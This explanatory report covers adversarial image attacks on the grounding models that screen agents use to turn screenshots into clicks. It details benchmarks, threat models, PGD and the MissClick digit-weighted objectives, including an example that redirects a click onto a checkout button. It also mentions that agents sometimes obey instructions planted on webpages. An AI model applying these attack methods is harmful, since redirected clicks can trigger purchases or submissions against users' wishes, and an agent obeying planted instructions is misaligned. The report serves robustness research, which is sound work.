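# Adversarial attacks on GUI grounding and click prediction in screen agents

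## How a screen agent turns a picture into a click

A screen agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer or phone, such as filling in forms, testing websites or comparing prices across shops, by viewing screenshots and then clicking, typing and scrolling. Before it can click anything, the agent has to find the place on the screenshot that matches a description such as "the Submit button". Researchers call this step graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. The model that performs it is a grounding model, whether it is separate or part of the agent.

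An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input that causes a wrong output. Researchers studied such attacks for years on image classifiers, where the result is a wrong label. An attack on a screen agent can cause a wrong click, which can submit a form or buy something.

### From the task to the mouse

Google's *Computer use*, part of the developer documentation for Gemini models, describes a loop that most agents follow in some form. If a user asks for a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii, the developer's program sends the model the request and a screenshot of the browser. The model returns an action. In Google's sample response, this is a click at x = 450, y = 120, with a note explaining that the click is on the search box, where the agent will type the destination. A safety system may attach a decision to allow the action, ask the user to confirm it, or block it. The program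 then converts the coordinates to pixels and clicks there. It sends the model a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

The model outputs two numbers as coordinates, and ordinary code clicks whatever is at that point. Google's sample program prints the model's stated intent and then clicks, without checking that the intended target, such as a search box, is actually there. So if the model states the right intent but gives a wrong coordinate, the program still clicks the wrong place.

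The screen may also change between the screenshot and the click, which leaves the model acting on a stale screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, Claude can return several actions at once (click, type, take a screenshot), so the later actions are also based on that earlier screenshot.

Some agents use one model for everything. Others use a planner, which reads the task and describes the next element to act on, and a grounding model, which finds that element on the screen. *MHVF* (2026), a paper on improving grounding without extra training, includes one such pair in its literature comparison, with GPT-4o as the planner and the open model OS-Atlas-7B as the grounding model.

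Early agents relied less on the picture and read the page's underlying structure, such as the DOM, the browser's internal tree of page elements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *BAMI* that research moved on because these structures are often missing or do not match what the screen shows. An agent that works from pixels can operate nearly any program, but it locates things from an image, and other people can often change parts of that image.

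### Four ways to write down a place

The most common output is a point, written as text. Many grounding models give each coordinate on a scale from 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the screen. They write the number digit by digit. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen family of models writes the coordinate 789 as three tokens (the units in which a language model reads and writes), one each for 7, 8 and 9. A pattern matcher then extracts the numbers from the text.

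Google's sample click shows the conversion. Its example screen is 1440 pixels wide and 900 high, so the output (450, 120) becomes:

- x: 450 / 1000 × 1440 = 648 pixels from the left
- y: 120 / 1000 × 900 = 108 pixels from the top

One unit spans 1.44 pixels across and 0.9 pixels down. On a 4K display (3840 by 2160), the same output lands at (1728, 259), and one unit spans 3.84 pixels across and 2.16 down. A 16-pixel checkbox on that display is only about four units wide, so a small error can miss it. Changing the first digit of a three-digit coordinate by one moves the click 100 units, or 144 pixels across the smaller screen, while changing the last digit by one moves it only one unit. The MissClick attack builds on this.

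Claude gives coordinates in pixels of the screenshot it received, rather than on the 0 to 1000 scale that some other systems use. If a developer shrinks a 4K screenshot to 1280 by 720 before sending it, their program has to multiply each coordinate by three before clicking.

Other grounding models output a box instead of a point. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacks one model of each kind: UGround-V1-7B, which outputs a point, and OS-Atlas-Base-7B, which outputs the corners of a rectangle, (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂). The agent clicks the rectangle's center, ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (y₁ + y₂)/2), so a box of (400, 100, 500, 140) produces the same click as the point (450, 120). An error in one edge moves the click by half the size of the error. If the right edge comes out as 600 instead of 500, for example, the click moves by 50 units.

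An agent can also avoid coordinates by choosing from a list. Set-of-mark is a method that draws numbered boxes on the screenshot, so that the model names a number. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, trace the route from there to the click. The program first collects the page elements that the agent could act on. These are the candidates, and each has an identifier, such as a numeric tag. The model answers in free text, perhaps that the next action is "Click [21]" because item 21 matches the product. The program discards the explanation, keeps the command, looks up candidate 21 and clicks it. In some agents the candidates come from the DOM and reach the model as text, but there too the model needs the screenshot to tell similar items apart. (The identifiers can change each time the page loads, a complication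 that the WebMirage attack has to deal with.)

When an agent picks from a numbered list of candidate elements, a wrong number always hits a real element, provided it is on the list, whereas a wrong coordinate may fall on empty background and do nothing.

The last format drops text altogether. GUI-Actor, a grounding model from 2025, adds an output layer called a coordinate-free action head, which scores regions of the screenshot directly, and the click goes to a high-scoring region. *Seg2Click* (2026) similarly marks the clickable area pixel by pixel. Starting from the same small base model, it scores 47.0% on the hard benchmark ScreenSpot-Pro, 4.8 points above GUI-Actor. Attacks on coordinate digits don't apply to this format, but the input is still a picture, so an attacker with access to the model could presumably target the region scores instead.

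### When a click counts as correct

Nearly all the experiments count a click as correct if it falls inside the target box, a rectangle that annotators draw around the correct element. *GUI-Lens* (2026), a method that crops the screenshot in stages, calls the percentage of correct clicks point-in-box accuracy. A model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on unmodified screenshots, the baseline for any attack.

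ScreenSpot-v2, one of two frequently used benchmarks, has 1,272 instructions on mobile, desktop and web screens (*Learning from Reliable Negatives*, 2026). Its makers corrected the original ScreenSpot by re-annotating 11.3% of the samples to fix wrong boxes and ambiguous instructions (*Right Click, Wrong Box*, 2026). Most ScreenSpot-v2 targets are easy for current models.

ScreenSpot-Pro is much harder. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li et al., 2025) collected high-resolution screens from 23 professional applications, and the best model tested scored 18.9%. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* lists programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB alongside three operating systems, with 604 icons and 977 text elements in total. *Seg2Click* groups the targets by size, and those in the smallest group each cover at most 0.01% of the screenshot, equivalent to a square about 29 pixels wide on a 4K display.

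Scores have risen fast since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a score of 92.7% for that model on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools. *GroundAnything* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at 93.17% and its own fast grounding model at 95.60% on ScreenSpot-v2. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including some of the small open models that attack researchers favor, with a single click per instruction.

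| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 92.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens cropping | – | 87.9% | *MHVF* |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| GroundAnything | 95.6% | 76.0% | *GroundAnything* |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 95.5% | 58.3% | Kumar and colleagues |
| Seg2Click-9B | 94.1% | 55.2% | *Seg2Click* |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 87.8% | 40.7% | Kumar and colleagues |
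| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.3% | 27.4% | Kumar and colleagues |

These numbers depend a good deal on the set-up. Kumar and colleagues sent full-resolution images to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got only 45.2% on ScreenSpot-v2, about half the score of the much smaller Qwen model. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) names unscaled screenshots as the most common cause of poor click accuracy, because the service shrinks oversized images before the model receives them, and the model's coordinates no longer match the developer's screen. The low score may well reflect this mismatch more than the model's ability.

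Screen agents also misclick without an attacker. According to Anthropic's guide, a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen shrinks to about 5 pixels at 1280 by 720, and a model can click the wrong element when several look alike. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 errors that the grounding model TianXi-Action-7B made on ScreenSpot-Pro. In 27, a similar region or misleading wording had distracted the model. In ten, it found the right element but clicked slightly off it, and in seven it failed to recognize the target at all. Fifty errors from one model is a small sample, but it suggests that models already confuse similar elements and that an attacker could make this worse.

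The target-box rule doesn't account for what a click does, so it counts some harmless clicks as misses. A click outside the box sometimes does the same thing as a click inside it. A product's photo and its title, for example, may both open the same page. *Right Click, Wrong Box* therefore proposes grading clicks by their effect. The paper's audit of ScreenSpot-v2 found clickable alternatives like these to be much more common on the web than on other platforms.

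The remaining misses also vary in severity. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent may recover from a near miss, while a click on an unrelated control may trigger an unwanted action. They measure error relative to target size by dividing the distance between the click and the box's center by √(w × h), where w and h are the box's width and height. A click 32 pixels from the center scores 2 on a 16-pixel checkbox but 0.25 on a square tile 128 pixels wide, where it is still inside the box.

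### What the attacker wants, and what it takes

An untargeted attack tries to make the click land anywhere outside the target box, while a targeted attack tries to move it onto an element the attacker chose. The targeted attack is much harder because the click has to land in a small area. A button of 100 by 40 pixels covers about 0.3% of a 1440 by 900 screen, so a targeted attack toward a button of that size has to hit that 0.3%, while an untargeted attack on the button succeeds if the click lands anywhere else on the screen. Output that the program cannot parse widens the gap, because it produces no click, which Ran and Zhao count as a success for the untargeted attack and a failure for the targeted one.

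The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attack achieves its aim, and it depends heavily on which cases a study counts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misses 11.7% of the time on clean ScreenSpot-v2 screenshots, so an untargeted attack that had no effect would have a success rate of 11.7% if the study counted every task, and 0% if it counted only tasks the model got right before the attack.

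A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has only its outputs. Anyone can download OS-Atlas or UGround and run white-box attacks on them, but the weights of GPT-6 Astra and Claude are not public. To attack a closed model, an attacker can query it repeatedly or optimize an attack against another model and hope it also works on the closed one, which is called transfer. This limits what we can learn about the strongest agents from white-box experiments. In the *MHVF* comparison, OS-Atlas-7B scores between 31.0% and 49.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro even with various search methods added, so it is far weaker at grounding than current frontier models.

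An attacker can also have white-box access without controlling the victim's computer. In Han and colleagues' setup, the attacker prepares an image offline with full knowledge of the agent's code and model, and controls only that image during the attack.

Attackers who alter pixels usually work within a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Ran and Zhao use 16 out of 255. Screens store each pixel as three color values from 0 to 255, so under this budget a value of 200 may end up anywhere between 184 and 216. The budget is meant to keep the change hard to notice, but it doesn't limit how many values change, so the attack may alter every pixel on the screen.

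To find a good change within the budget, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Madry and colleagues published in 2018. The attacker first defines a loss L, a number that measures how well the attack is going. It could be the distance between the predicted click and the correct element, which an untargeted attack wants to increase. It could also be the mismatch between the model's output and the coordinates of the attacker's chosen button, which a targeted attack wants to reduce. The gradient of L shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. PGD then repeats one update many times:

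δ ← clip(δ ± α · sign(∇L), −ε, +ε)

Here δ is the change made so far to each pixel value, α is the step size, and ε is the budget. The step is added to increase the loss and subtracted to reduce it. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. Clipping, the "projected" part of the method, keeps the total change within the budget. For example, with a budget of 16 and a step of 2, a value that has already risen by 15 would be up by 17 after another upward step, so clipping cuts the increase back to 16. The altered values must also stay within the normal range for an image.

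### No instruction to obey

Most security work on screen agents concerns a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction on a page and the agent obeys it. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands found on webpages or in images, even against the user's wishes. Anthropic and Google offer classifiers that scan screenshots for planted instructions.

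In an attack on grounding, the agent keeps the user's goal but fails to find the right place on the screen to act, and the attacker inserts no instructions. Han and colleagues make the same distinction. They say injection depends on the agent following inserted instructions or cues, whereas their attack changes how the agent matches its intended action to the elements on the page. A scanner that looks for commands would find none in a subtly altered product photo, though it might still react to the odd pixels. Training a model to distrust strangers' instructions probably doesn't help much either, since there are none to distrust.

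Several kinds of people could alter what a screen agent views, with very different reach:

- An advertiser supplies an image for a slot on someone else's page. The site decides where it appears and what surrounds it.
- A seller uploads a product thumbnail, and anyone with an account can usually upload a profile photo. This is all that Han and colleagues allow their attacker at the time of the attack. The attacker cannot edit the page's code or the user's request.
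- The author of a page controls everything inside it, including the layout, the icons and the moment at which things move. WebInject, an earlier attack that Han and colleagues describe, assumes control of the entire rendered page.
- An app on the same device can open windows and show notifications outside the browser, and may be able to change the screen just before a click.
- A supplier of training data acts long before any of this, by teaching the grounding model a hidden response to some visual trigger. The trigger still has to appear on the screen later, so this attacker needs a second way in.

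Ran and Zhao's pixel attack doesn't fit neatly anywhere on this list. It perturbs the image after capture, and the perturbation may cover the whole screenshot. An advertiser can't do that, and even a page's author can't control the browser's toolbar or the rest of the desktop. An attacker who works through the page also needs the altered pixels to remain effective after the agent processes the image. Shrinking a 4K screen to 1280 by 720 turns every nine pixels into one, which would blur much of a fine pattern unless the attacker planned for it.

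## The first tests of adversarial images on grounding models

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) ran the first experiments in this line of research, reported in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*. They took both of their attacks from earlier work on photographs. (Haoren Zhao, the lead author, is not the Zhao who co-wrote *MissClick*.)

*Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on MiniGPT-v2, a general model that can draw a box around whatever a phrase describes. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. MiniGPT-v2 got about 81% right on clean photographs. An attack on the model's internal representation of the image cut this to 23.24%, and an attack on the text of its answer cut it to 38.90%.

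Gao and colleagues also tried to control where the model placed the box. They could force it into the top-left corner, a region covering 4% of the image, 61.84% of the time. Moving it onto another object in the same photograph worked 30.14% of the time, and 8.89% of boxes matched that object without any attack. They suggest that real objects were harder targets because their boxes are smaller and vary in position. An attacker who wants a screen agent to click a particular button faces this harder task.

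### The models and the ordinary noise

Zhao and colleagues attacked three grounding models on ScreenSpot-v2. The oldest is SeeClick, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built on the general model Qwen-VL. It takes a 448 by 448 image and writes a point as two short decimals, such as (0.49, 0.40). The other two, OS-Atlas-Base-7B and UGround-V1-7B, build on the newer Qwen2-VL, which accepts images of any size (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *OS-ATLAS*). None of the three is a strong model today. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) lists OS-Atlas-7B at 85.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 and the later GUI-Owl-32B at 93.2%.

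Before attacking, the researchers checked how the models cope with ordinary image damage. They added random noise, blurred the screenshots, shifted the colors and changed the contrast. They left out lighting, rotation and perspective, since screenshots don't come from a camera. The largest loss was 5.27 points, for OS-Atlas under blur. (These filters leave the layout alone. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) later tested zoom and restyling.)

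Shrinking the screenshot lowered accuracy much more. Zhao and colleagues capped the image at 200,704 pixels, the number SeeClick receives, which would reduce a 1920 by 1080 screen to about 597 by 336. Accuracy fell from 82.33% to 44.85% for OS-Atlas and from 86.81% to 70.20% for UGround.

### Pushing the embedding away

The untargeted attack works on the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns the screenshot into lists of numbers called embeddings. The language model reads these together with the instruction and writes the coordinates. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that moves the embedding as far as possible from its clean value:

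maximize ‖f(s + δ) − f(s)‖², with no pixel value changing by more than 16 out of 255

Here s is the screenshot and f is the vision encoder. The attack runs 100 steps of projected gradient descent with a step size of 1. On the unmodified screenshot both the distance and its gradient are zero, so the search needs a little random noise to start.

The formula doesn't include the instruction, so an attacker can prepare the image without knowing what the user will ask for. The attacker needs only the encoder's weights, but can't choose where the click lands.

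Attacking only the encoder is more practical than an attack that needs the whole model, because many models reuse the same public encoders. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea for general vision-language models and cut captioning performance by 94.5% without using the language model, the task or any labels. It changed the objective from the distance between embeddings to the angle between them. Mei, Wang and colleagues reasoned that an attack on distance can concentrate its changes in a few dimensions that the rest of the model barely uses. If so, the version that Zhao and colleagues used may understate what an encoder attack can do.

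Ran and Zhao later tested whether the distance attack transfers between grounding models. Images optimized against UGround made OS-Atlas miss 54.72% of the time, but images optimized against OS-Atlas made UGround miss only 14.16% of the time. Both models derive from Qwen2-VL, so even the higher rate is weak evidence about transfer to an unrelated model.

### Raising the probability of a coordinate

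The targeted attack needs the whole model. The attacker writes down the answer the model should give, as a string of tokens t₁ to t_K, and looks for the perturbation that makes this string most likely:

maximize Σₖ log P(tₖ | t₁ … tₖ₋₁, s + δ, x)

The sum runs over the tokens of the attacker's answer, and x is the user's instruction. Each term is the log probability the model assigns to the next token, given the altered screenshot and the tokens before it. Because the formula includes x, the attacker optimizes the image for a particular instruction, and it may fail if the user words the request differently.

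The formula treats a coordinate as ordinary text. Doubling the probability of the correct hundreds digit adds log 2 to the sum, and so does doubling that of the correct ones digit, although the hundreds digit has a far larger effect on where the click lands.

The target was a region in the top-left corner covering 0.04% of the image. If the region has the same proportions as the screen, it spans 2% of the screen's width and height, or 29 by 18 pixels on a 1440 by 900 display.

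### The results

All numbers below are averages over six categories (text and icons on mobile, desktop and web). Accuracy under attack follows from the clean accuracy and the untargeted success rate in each category.

| Image size | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | OS-Atlas | 82.33% | 34.7% | 59.00% | 0.43% |
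| High | UGround | 86.81% | 51.7% | 41.32% | 9.85% |
| Low | SeeClick | 52.07% | 13.3% | 72.73% | 76.33% |
| Low | OS-Atlas | 44.85% | 17.6% | 63.37% | 3.66% |
| Low | UGround | 70.20% | 21.4% | 70.90% | 23.30% |

The untargeted attack lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy by about 48 points at high resolution, roughly nine times as much as blur did. The targeted attack almost completely failed on OS-Atlas, moving about five of 1,272 clicks into the target corner. It worked somewhat better on UGround and very well on SeeClick.

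Success rates varied widely across platforms and between icons and text. At high resolution, the targeted attack on UGround succeeded for 25.71% of desktop icons but only 2.07% of text on mobile screens. Zhao and colleagues think mobile screens are the most robust because their interfaces are simpler. On every platform, the attack redirected UGround more often when the instruction was about an icon rather than text. UGround is also less accurate on icons even without an attack, so perhaps a click is easier to move when the model's prediction is less certain.

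### What these success rates measure

The untargeted success rate is the relative fall in accuracy:

success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

A fall in accuracy can undercount the answers that an attack changes, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and an attack breaks 40 of these but also turns four wrong clicks into right ones, leaving 44 correct. The relative fall in accuracy is 36/80, or 45%, although the attack broke half of the correct clicks.

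Later studies use "attack success rate" for different quantities. Ran and Zhao count only the tasks that the model got right before the attack, and pool them. Zhao and colleagues give their six categories equal weight, so desktop screens count for a third of the average although they make up only about a quarter of the tasks. In research on photographs, *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports the drop in accuracy as the attack success rate.

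This matters little for the untargeted attack. When Ran and Zhao reran the embedding attack with the same budget and number of steps, they got 58.45% on OS-Atlas and 42.21% on UGround, within one percentage point of the original results.

The targeted results are much harder to compare because the targets differ. Ran and Zhao aim at real interface elements, with a median area of 0.798% of the screen, about 20 times the area of the corner region. Gao and colleagues' corner was 100 times as large as that region. A click that lands slightly off the intended point might still hit an ordinary button but would miss the smaller corner. But that corner often contains nothing to click, so even a hit might have no effect.

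Using one fixed position is also a problem. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) moved the same icons across a 40 by 40 grid on ten screenshots and found that each of five grounding models had regions where its accuracy dropped sharply. When they shifted real ScreenSpot-Pro targets into these regions, accuracy fell by 17.6 points on average. They did not test OS-Atlas or UGround, and they measured correct clicks rather than attacks. Still, if accuracy varies this much with position, the ease of steering a model's clicks to a given spot probably does too, so results for a single corner can't be assumed to hold for the whole screen.

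### Does a smaller image make the attack easier?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attacks succeed more often at low resolution. For UGround, this holds on every metric. The untargeted attack reduced its accuracy by about 35 points at high resolution and 49 at low. For OS-Atlas, it depends on the metric. The attack's success rate rose from 59.00% at high resolution to 63.37% at low, but the drop in accuracy shrank from about 48 points to 27 because the model was much less accurate at low resolution even without the attack. Targeted attacks succeeded more often at low resolution on both models.

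Theory suggests, however, that larger images should be more vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for many standard networks before training, vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of input values if the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same. Each altered pixel can shift the output slightly toward the attacker's goal, and a larger image has more pixels to alter. In their experiments, the pattern persisted after ordinary training.

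The most likely explanation is that shrinking the screenshots removed pixels the attacker could use but also blurred the text and icons the model relies on, so a weaker attack may be enough to change the answer. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, partly avoided this problem by comparing general models whose encoders were made for different image sizes. With CLIP encoders, moving from 224 to 336 pixels per side raised the captioning score under the strongest attack from 6.32 to 12.54. With SigLIP encoders, moving from 224 to 384 pixels lowered it slightly, from 7.32 to 6.90. Scores without an attack were all above 116, so both families performed very poorly under attack at either size.

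The low-resolution setting also allows fewer pixels than current agents use. A 1280 by 720 screenshot has more than four times the number of pixels the cap allowed.

### Are boxes harder to attack than points?

OS-Atlas had the lowest targeted success rate at both resolutions, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may be because it outputs a box rather than a point. This is plausible because a box takes four numbers instead of two, so the attack has to get more digits right. If each digit had an independent 90% chance of being right, a point with six digits would be exactly right 53% of the time and a box with twelve digits 28% of the time.

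But the attack doesn't need to match a box exactly. The agent clicks the box's center, so an error in one edge moves the click by only half as much, and errors in opposite edges can cancel. OS-Atlas and UGround also differ in their training data, which could affect the result as much as the output format does. According to Wu and colleagues, OS-Atlas was trained on both points and boxes, so one could run a much cleaner test by attacking that model in both formats.

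Ran and Zhao's re-run gives some reason to doubt that output format explains the gap between the two models. With the same coordinate-string objective but real elements as targets, the attack succeeded 13.13% of the time on OS-Atlas and 15.61% on UGround, a far smaller gap than the original 0.43% and 9.85%. The gap widens again under Ran and Zhao's improved objective, so the format may play some part. Predicting boxes did not protect OS-Atlas from the untargeted attack at high resolution, where it did worse than UGround.

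### A hard task or a poor objective?

It is still unclear why the targeted attack did so badly on the two newer models. A perturbation budget of 16 may be too small to steer a click to a small spot on a detailed screenshot. Or a suitable perturbation may exist within that budget, but maximizing the probability of a string may be a bad way to find it.

Forcing a model to write a chosen text is generally not difficult. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates approaching 100% for attacks that make LLaVA, a general vision-language model, produce a caption of the attacker's choice. A caption usually has more tokens than a pair of coordinates. SeeClick was also easy to redirect, with a success rate of 76.33%. However, both models are older designs that take small images of a fixed size, so these results may not hold for models that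 read a screenshot at full resolution.

The corner target explains part of the failure, since the same objective did better in Ran and Zhao's re-run with real elements. The corner's unusual position at the very edge of the screen may matter more than its small size, which is probably not the main reason. On OS-Atlas, the string objective hit the smallest quarter of Ran and Zhao's targets by area 19.4% of the time and the largest quarter only 9.0% of the time, although nearly all of these targets were still bigger than the corner region.

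Even with real elements as targets, the objective failed about 85% of the time. Zhao and colleagues tried only one targeted objective, so their experiment can't show whether it failed because the task is difficult or because the method is poor. Telling these apart requires trying a different objective on the same models with the same budget, as Ran and Zhao did with MissClick.

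## MissClick: attacking the digits of the coordinate

Ran and Zhao's results suggest that the coordinate-string objective was the problem. With the same models, budget and number of steps, MissClick redirected the click onto the attacker's chosen element in 44.86% of cases on OS-Atlas and 62.67% on UGround, three to four times as often as that objective did. It also made OS-Atlas miss in 75.07% of cases and UGround in 72.93%, about 17 and 31 percentage points more than Zhao and colleagues' embedding attack.

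MissClick exploits the fact that some digits of a coordinate affect the click more than others. Suppose a button runs from 420 to 480 across the screen, on the 0 to 1000 scale, and the model is about to write x = 450. Changing the ones digit gives 451 to 459, which is still on the button. Changing the tens digit makes the click miss only if the new digit is 0, 1 or 9. Changing the hundreds digit always makes it miss. An attack that treats the three digits alike spends much of its effort on changes that leave the click on the button.

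### Getting a gradient out of written digits

Projected gradient descent requires a number that changes smoothly as the pixels change, and the click position doesn't. The model writes the most probable digit, so if a small change in the image lowers the probability of a 4 from 0.60 to 0.59, the model still writes 4 and the click doesn't move. Each digit also becomes part of the input for the next one, and a gradient can't pass through the choice of digit.

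Ran and Zhao get around this with teacher forcing, a technique used to train language models. The attacker gives the model the screenshot, the instruction and a finished answer, and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the next token at each position in it. These probabilities do change smoothly with the pixels. The supplied answer contains the coordinates of the attacker's chosen element if the goal is to redirect the click, or the correct coordinates if the goal is to make the click miss. At each digit position, the attacker keeps only the scores for the tokens 0 to 9 and rescales them to add up to 1.

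The drawback is that every probability depends on the supplied digits before it. If the supplied answer is 830, the probabilities for the second digit are calculated with 8 as the first digit, which the model might never write by itself. An attack could therefore look successful under teacher forcing but fail when the model generates its own digits.

For this reason, the researchers measured success in a separate run. They saved the altered screenshot and gave it to the model with the original instruction and no supplied answer. The model generated its answer by choosing the most probable token from its whole vocabulary at each step. The researchers parsed the answer and checked where the click landed.

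### Missed clicks: pushing the average away

The objective for missed clicks replaces each digit with its average under the model's probabilities. Writing p(v) for the probability of digit v at a given position, the average digit is:

d̃ = Σᵥ v · p(v), for v from 0 to 9

A three-digit coordinate then becomes a "soft coordinate", in which each average digit counts according to its place:

c̃ = 100 · d̃₁ + 10 · d̃₂ + d̃₃

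If the correct coordinate is again 450, an altered image might give the hundreds digit a probability of 0.7 of being 4 and 0.3 of being 9, while the 5 and the 0 remain certain. The average hundreds digit is then 5.5, and the soft coordinate is 600. The model would still write 450, but the soft coordinate has moved 150 units, and the attacker can use its gradient to move it further. Once 9 becomes more probable than 4, the written coordinate jumps too.

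The attacker maximizes the squared distance between the soft click and the center of the correct element:

L = ‖r(c̃) − u‖²

Here u is that center, and r converts the model's output into a click. It leaves UGround's point unchanged and takes the center of OS-Atlas's soft box.

This objective accounts for a digit's place and value. Moving a tenth of the probability from 4 to 9 in the hundreds place shifts the soft coordinate by 50 units, while moving it from 4 to 5 shifts it by 10. In the ones place, the same changes shift it by 0.5 and 0.1 units. The standard alternative, which lowers the probability of the correct digits, accounts for neither place nor value. Its gain is the same whether the lost probability goes to 5 or to 9.

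### Redirected clicks: why the average fails

To redirect a click, Ran and Zhao tried the reverse, minimizing the distance between the soft click and the attacker's target. This worked only 15.73% of the time on OS-Atlas and 27.59% on UGround.

They explain the problem with an example. Suppose the target's hundreds digit is 5, and the attack has produced these probabilities: 0.48 on digit 1, 0.16 on digit 8 and 0.36 on digit 9. The average is

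1 × 0.48 + 8 × 0.16 + 9 × 0.36 = 5

so the soft coordinate is exactly where the attacker wanted it. But the model writes the most probable digit, which is 1, and the click lands about 400 units from the target. The digit 5 has no probability at all.

The same weakness matters little when the aim is a missed click. That attack pushes the average toward one end of the scale, where the most probable digit has to match it. An average above 8.5, for instance, is possible only if 9 has more than half of the probability. Many mixtures average to 5, however, and most of them don't make 5 the most probable digit. A missed click also doesn't require any particular digit, so a mixture that produces an unexpected one often still causes a miss.

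For redirection, MissClick therefore raises the probability of each target digit directly. It uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the desired token, and weights each digit by its place value a, which is 100, 10 or 1:

L = − Σ a · log p(target digit) / Σ a

The sums run over all the digits of the target's coordinates, which are two numbers for UGround and four for OS-Atlas. The attacker minimizes L. In a three-digit coordinate, the hundreds digit has about 90% of the weight, the tens digit 9% and the ones digit 1%.

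On OS-Atlas, the weighting raised the average probability of the target's hundreds digit from 0.818 to 0.922 and lowered that of the ones digit from 0.364 to 0.184. This helps the attacker overall, because a wrong ones digit moves the click by at most nine units. The median target has the area of a square about 89 units on a side, so a click can be off from its center by about 44 units in any direction and still hit.

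The loss is still a rough measure of distance. It penalizes all wrong digits in a given place equally, as Ran and Zhao acknowledge, so for a target digit of 5, a 4 is as bad as a 0. It can also overstate small errors near round numbers. If the target is 500, an answer of 499 has three wrong digits, although the click would land one unit away.

### Four objectives compared

The researchers counted only the ScreenSpot-v2 tasks that each model got right before the attack, which were 1,071 of 1,272 for OS-Atlas and 1,123 for UGround. Redirecting a click also requires a second element as a target. In 896 of the tasks, the screenshot had another annotated element that did not overlap the correct one, and the researchers picked one such element at random before running any attack. Of these 896 tasks, OS-Atlas had got 769 right and UGround 801. In one example, the attack moved UGround's click on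 a shopping page from the quantity field to the checkout button.

MissClick tests four objectives with identical settings for both aims, changing only the sign of the update and the coordinates in the supplied answer. In the table, "equal weights" means cross-entropy on the digits alone, with every digit counting the same.

| Objective | Missed, OS-Atlas | Missed, UGround | Redirected, OS-Atlas | Redirected, UGround |
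|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole coordinate string | 37.91% | 27.07% | 13.13% | 15.61% |
| Digits, equal weights | 43.88% | 26.98% | 35.24% | 50.69% |
| Digits, place weights | 62.65% | 53.87% | **44.86%** | **62.67%** |
| Soft-coordinate distance | **75.07%** | **72.93%** | 15.73% | 27.59% |

The missed-click results in the table support the argument about place value. Restricting the loss to the digits made little difference on OS-Atlas and none on UGround. Adding place weights raised the success rate by about 19 points on OS-Atlas and 27 on UGround. Switching to the soft coordinate, which also takes the value of the wrong digit into account, raised it by another 12 and 19 points.

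For redirected clicks, most of MissClick's gain over the whole-string objective came from targeting the digits with equal weights. This change added 22 points on OS-Atlas and 35 on UGround, about 70% and 75% of the total gain. Weighting the digits by place added the remaining 10 and 12 points.

It isn't obvious why dropping the other tokens helps so much. OS-Atlas repeats the user's instruction before it writes a box, so its string objective includes many words irrelevant to the click. But UGround gained more, even though its answer is little more than two numbers in brackets. Moving from string to digits also means calculating probabilities over the ten digits instead of the whole vocabulary, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of dropping the tokens. The experiment clearly shows that a better objective exists, but place value explains less than half of the improvement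 in redirection.

Every answer under MissClick contained valid coordinates, so unparseable answers did not inflate the first two columns. On UGround, MissClick caused missed clicks 42.48% of the time after 10 steps, about the same as the embedding attack after 100.

### Hits near the center, failures far away

When redirection succeeded, the click usually landed very close to the middle of the target. The median distance was 0.003 on OS-Atlas and 0.004 on UGround, with the screen measured as 1 wide and 1 high. When redirection failed, the median distance was about 0.49 on both models, so near misses seem to have been uncommon.

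This would explain why the size of the target hardly mattered. On OS-Atlas, MissClick hit the smallest quarter of the targets 46.8% of the time and the largest quarter 46.2%. On UGround, it hit the smallest quarter 59.6% of the time and the largest 66.8%. Once an attack gets the leading digits right, small buttons seem only slightly harder to hit than large ones, although they are harder to hit by accident.

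Distance mattered more. For the quarter of targets farthest from the correct element, with centers more than about 0.63 apart, the success rate fell to 32.0% on OS-Atlas and 52.0% on UGround. This may be because a nearby target often shares a hundreds digit with the correct element, which leaves the attack fewer digits to change. The equally weighted digit loss did worse at this distance too, with 25.3% and 43.5%.

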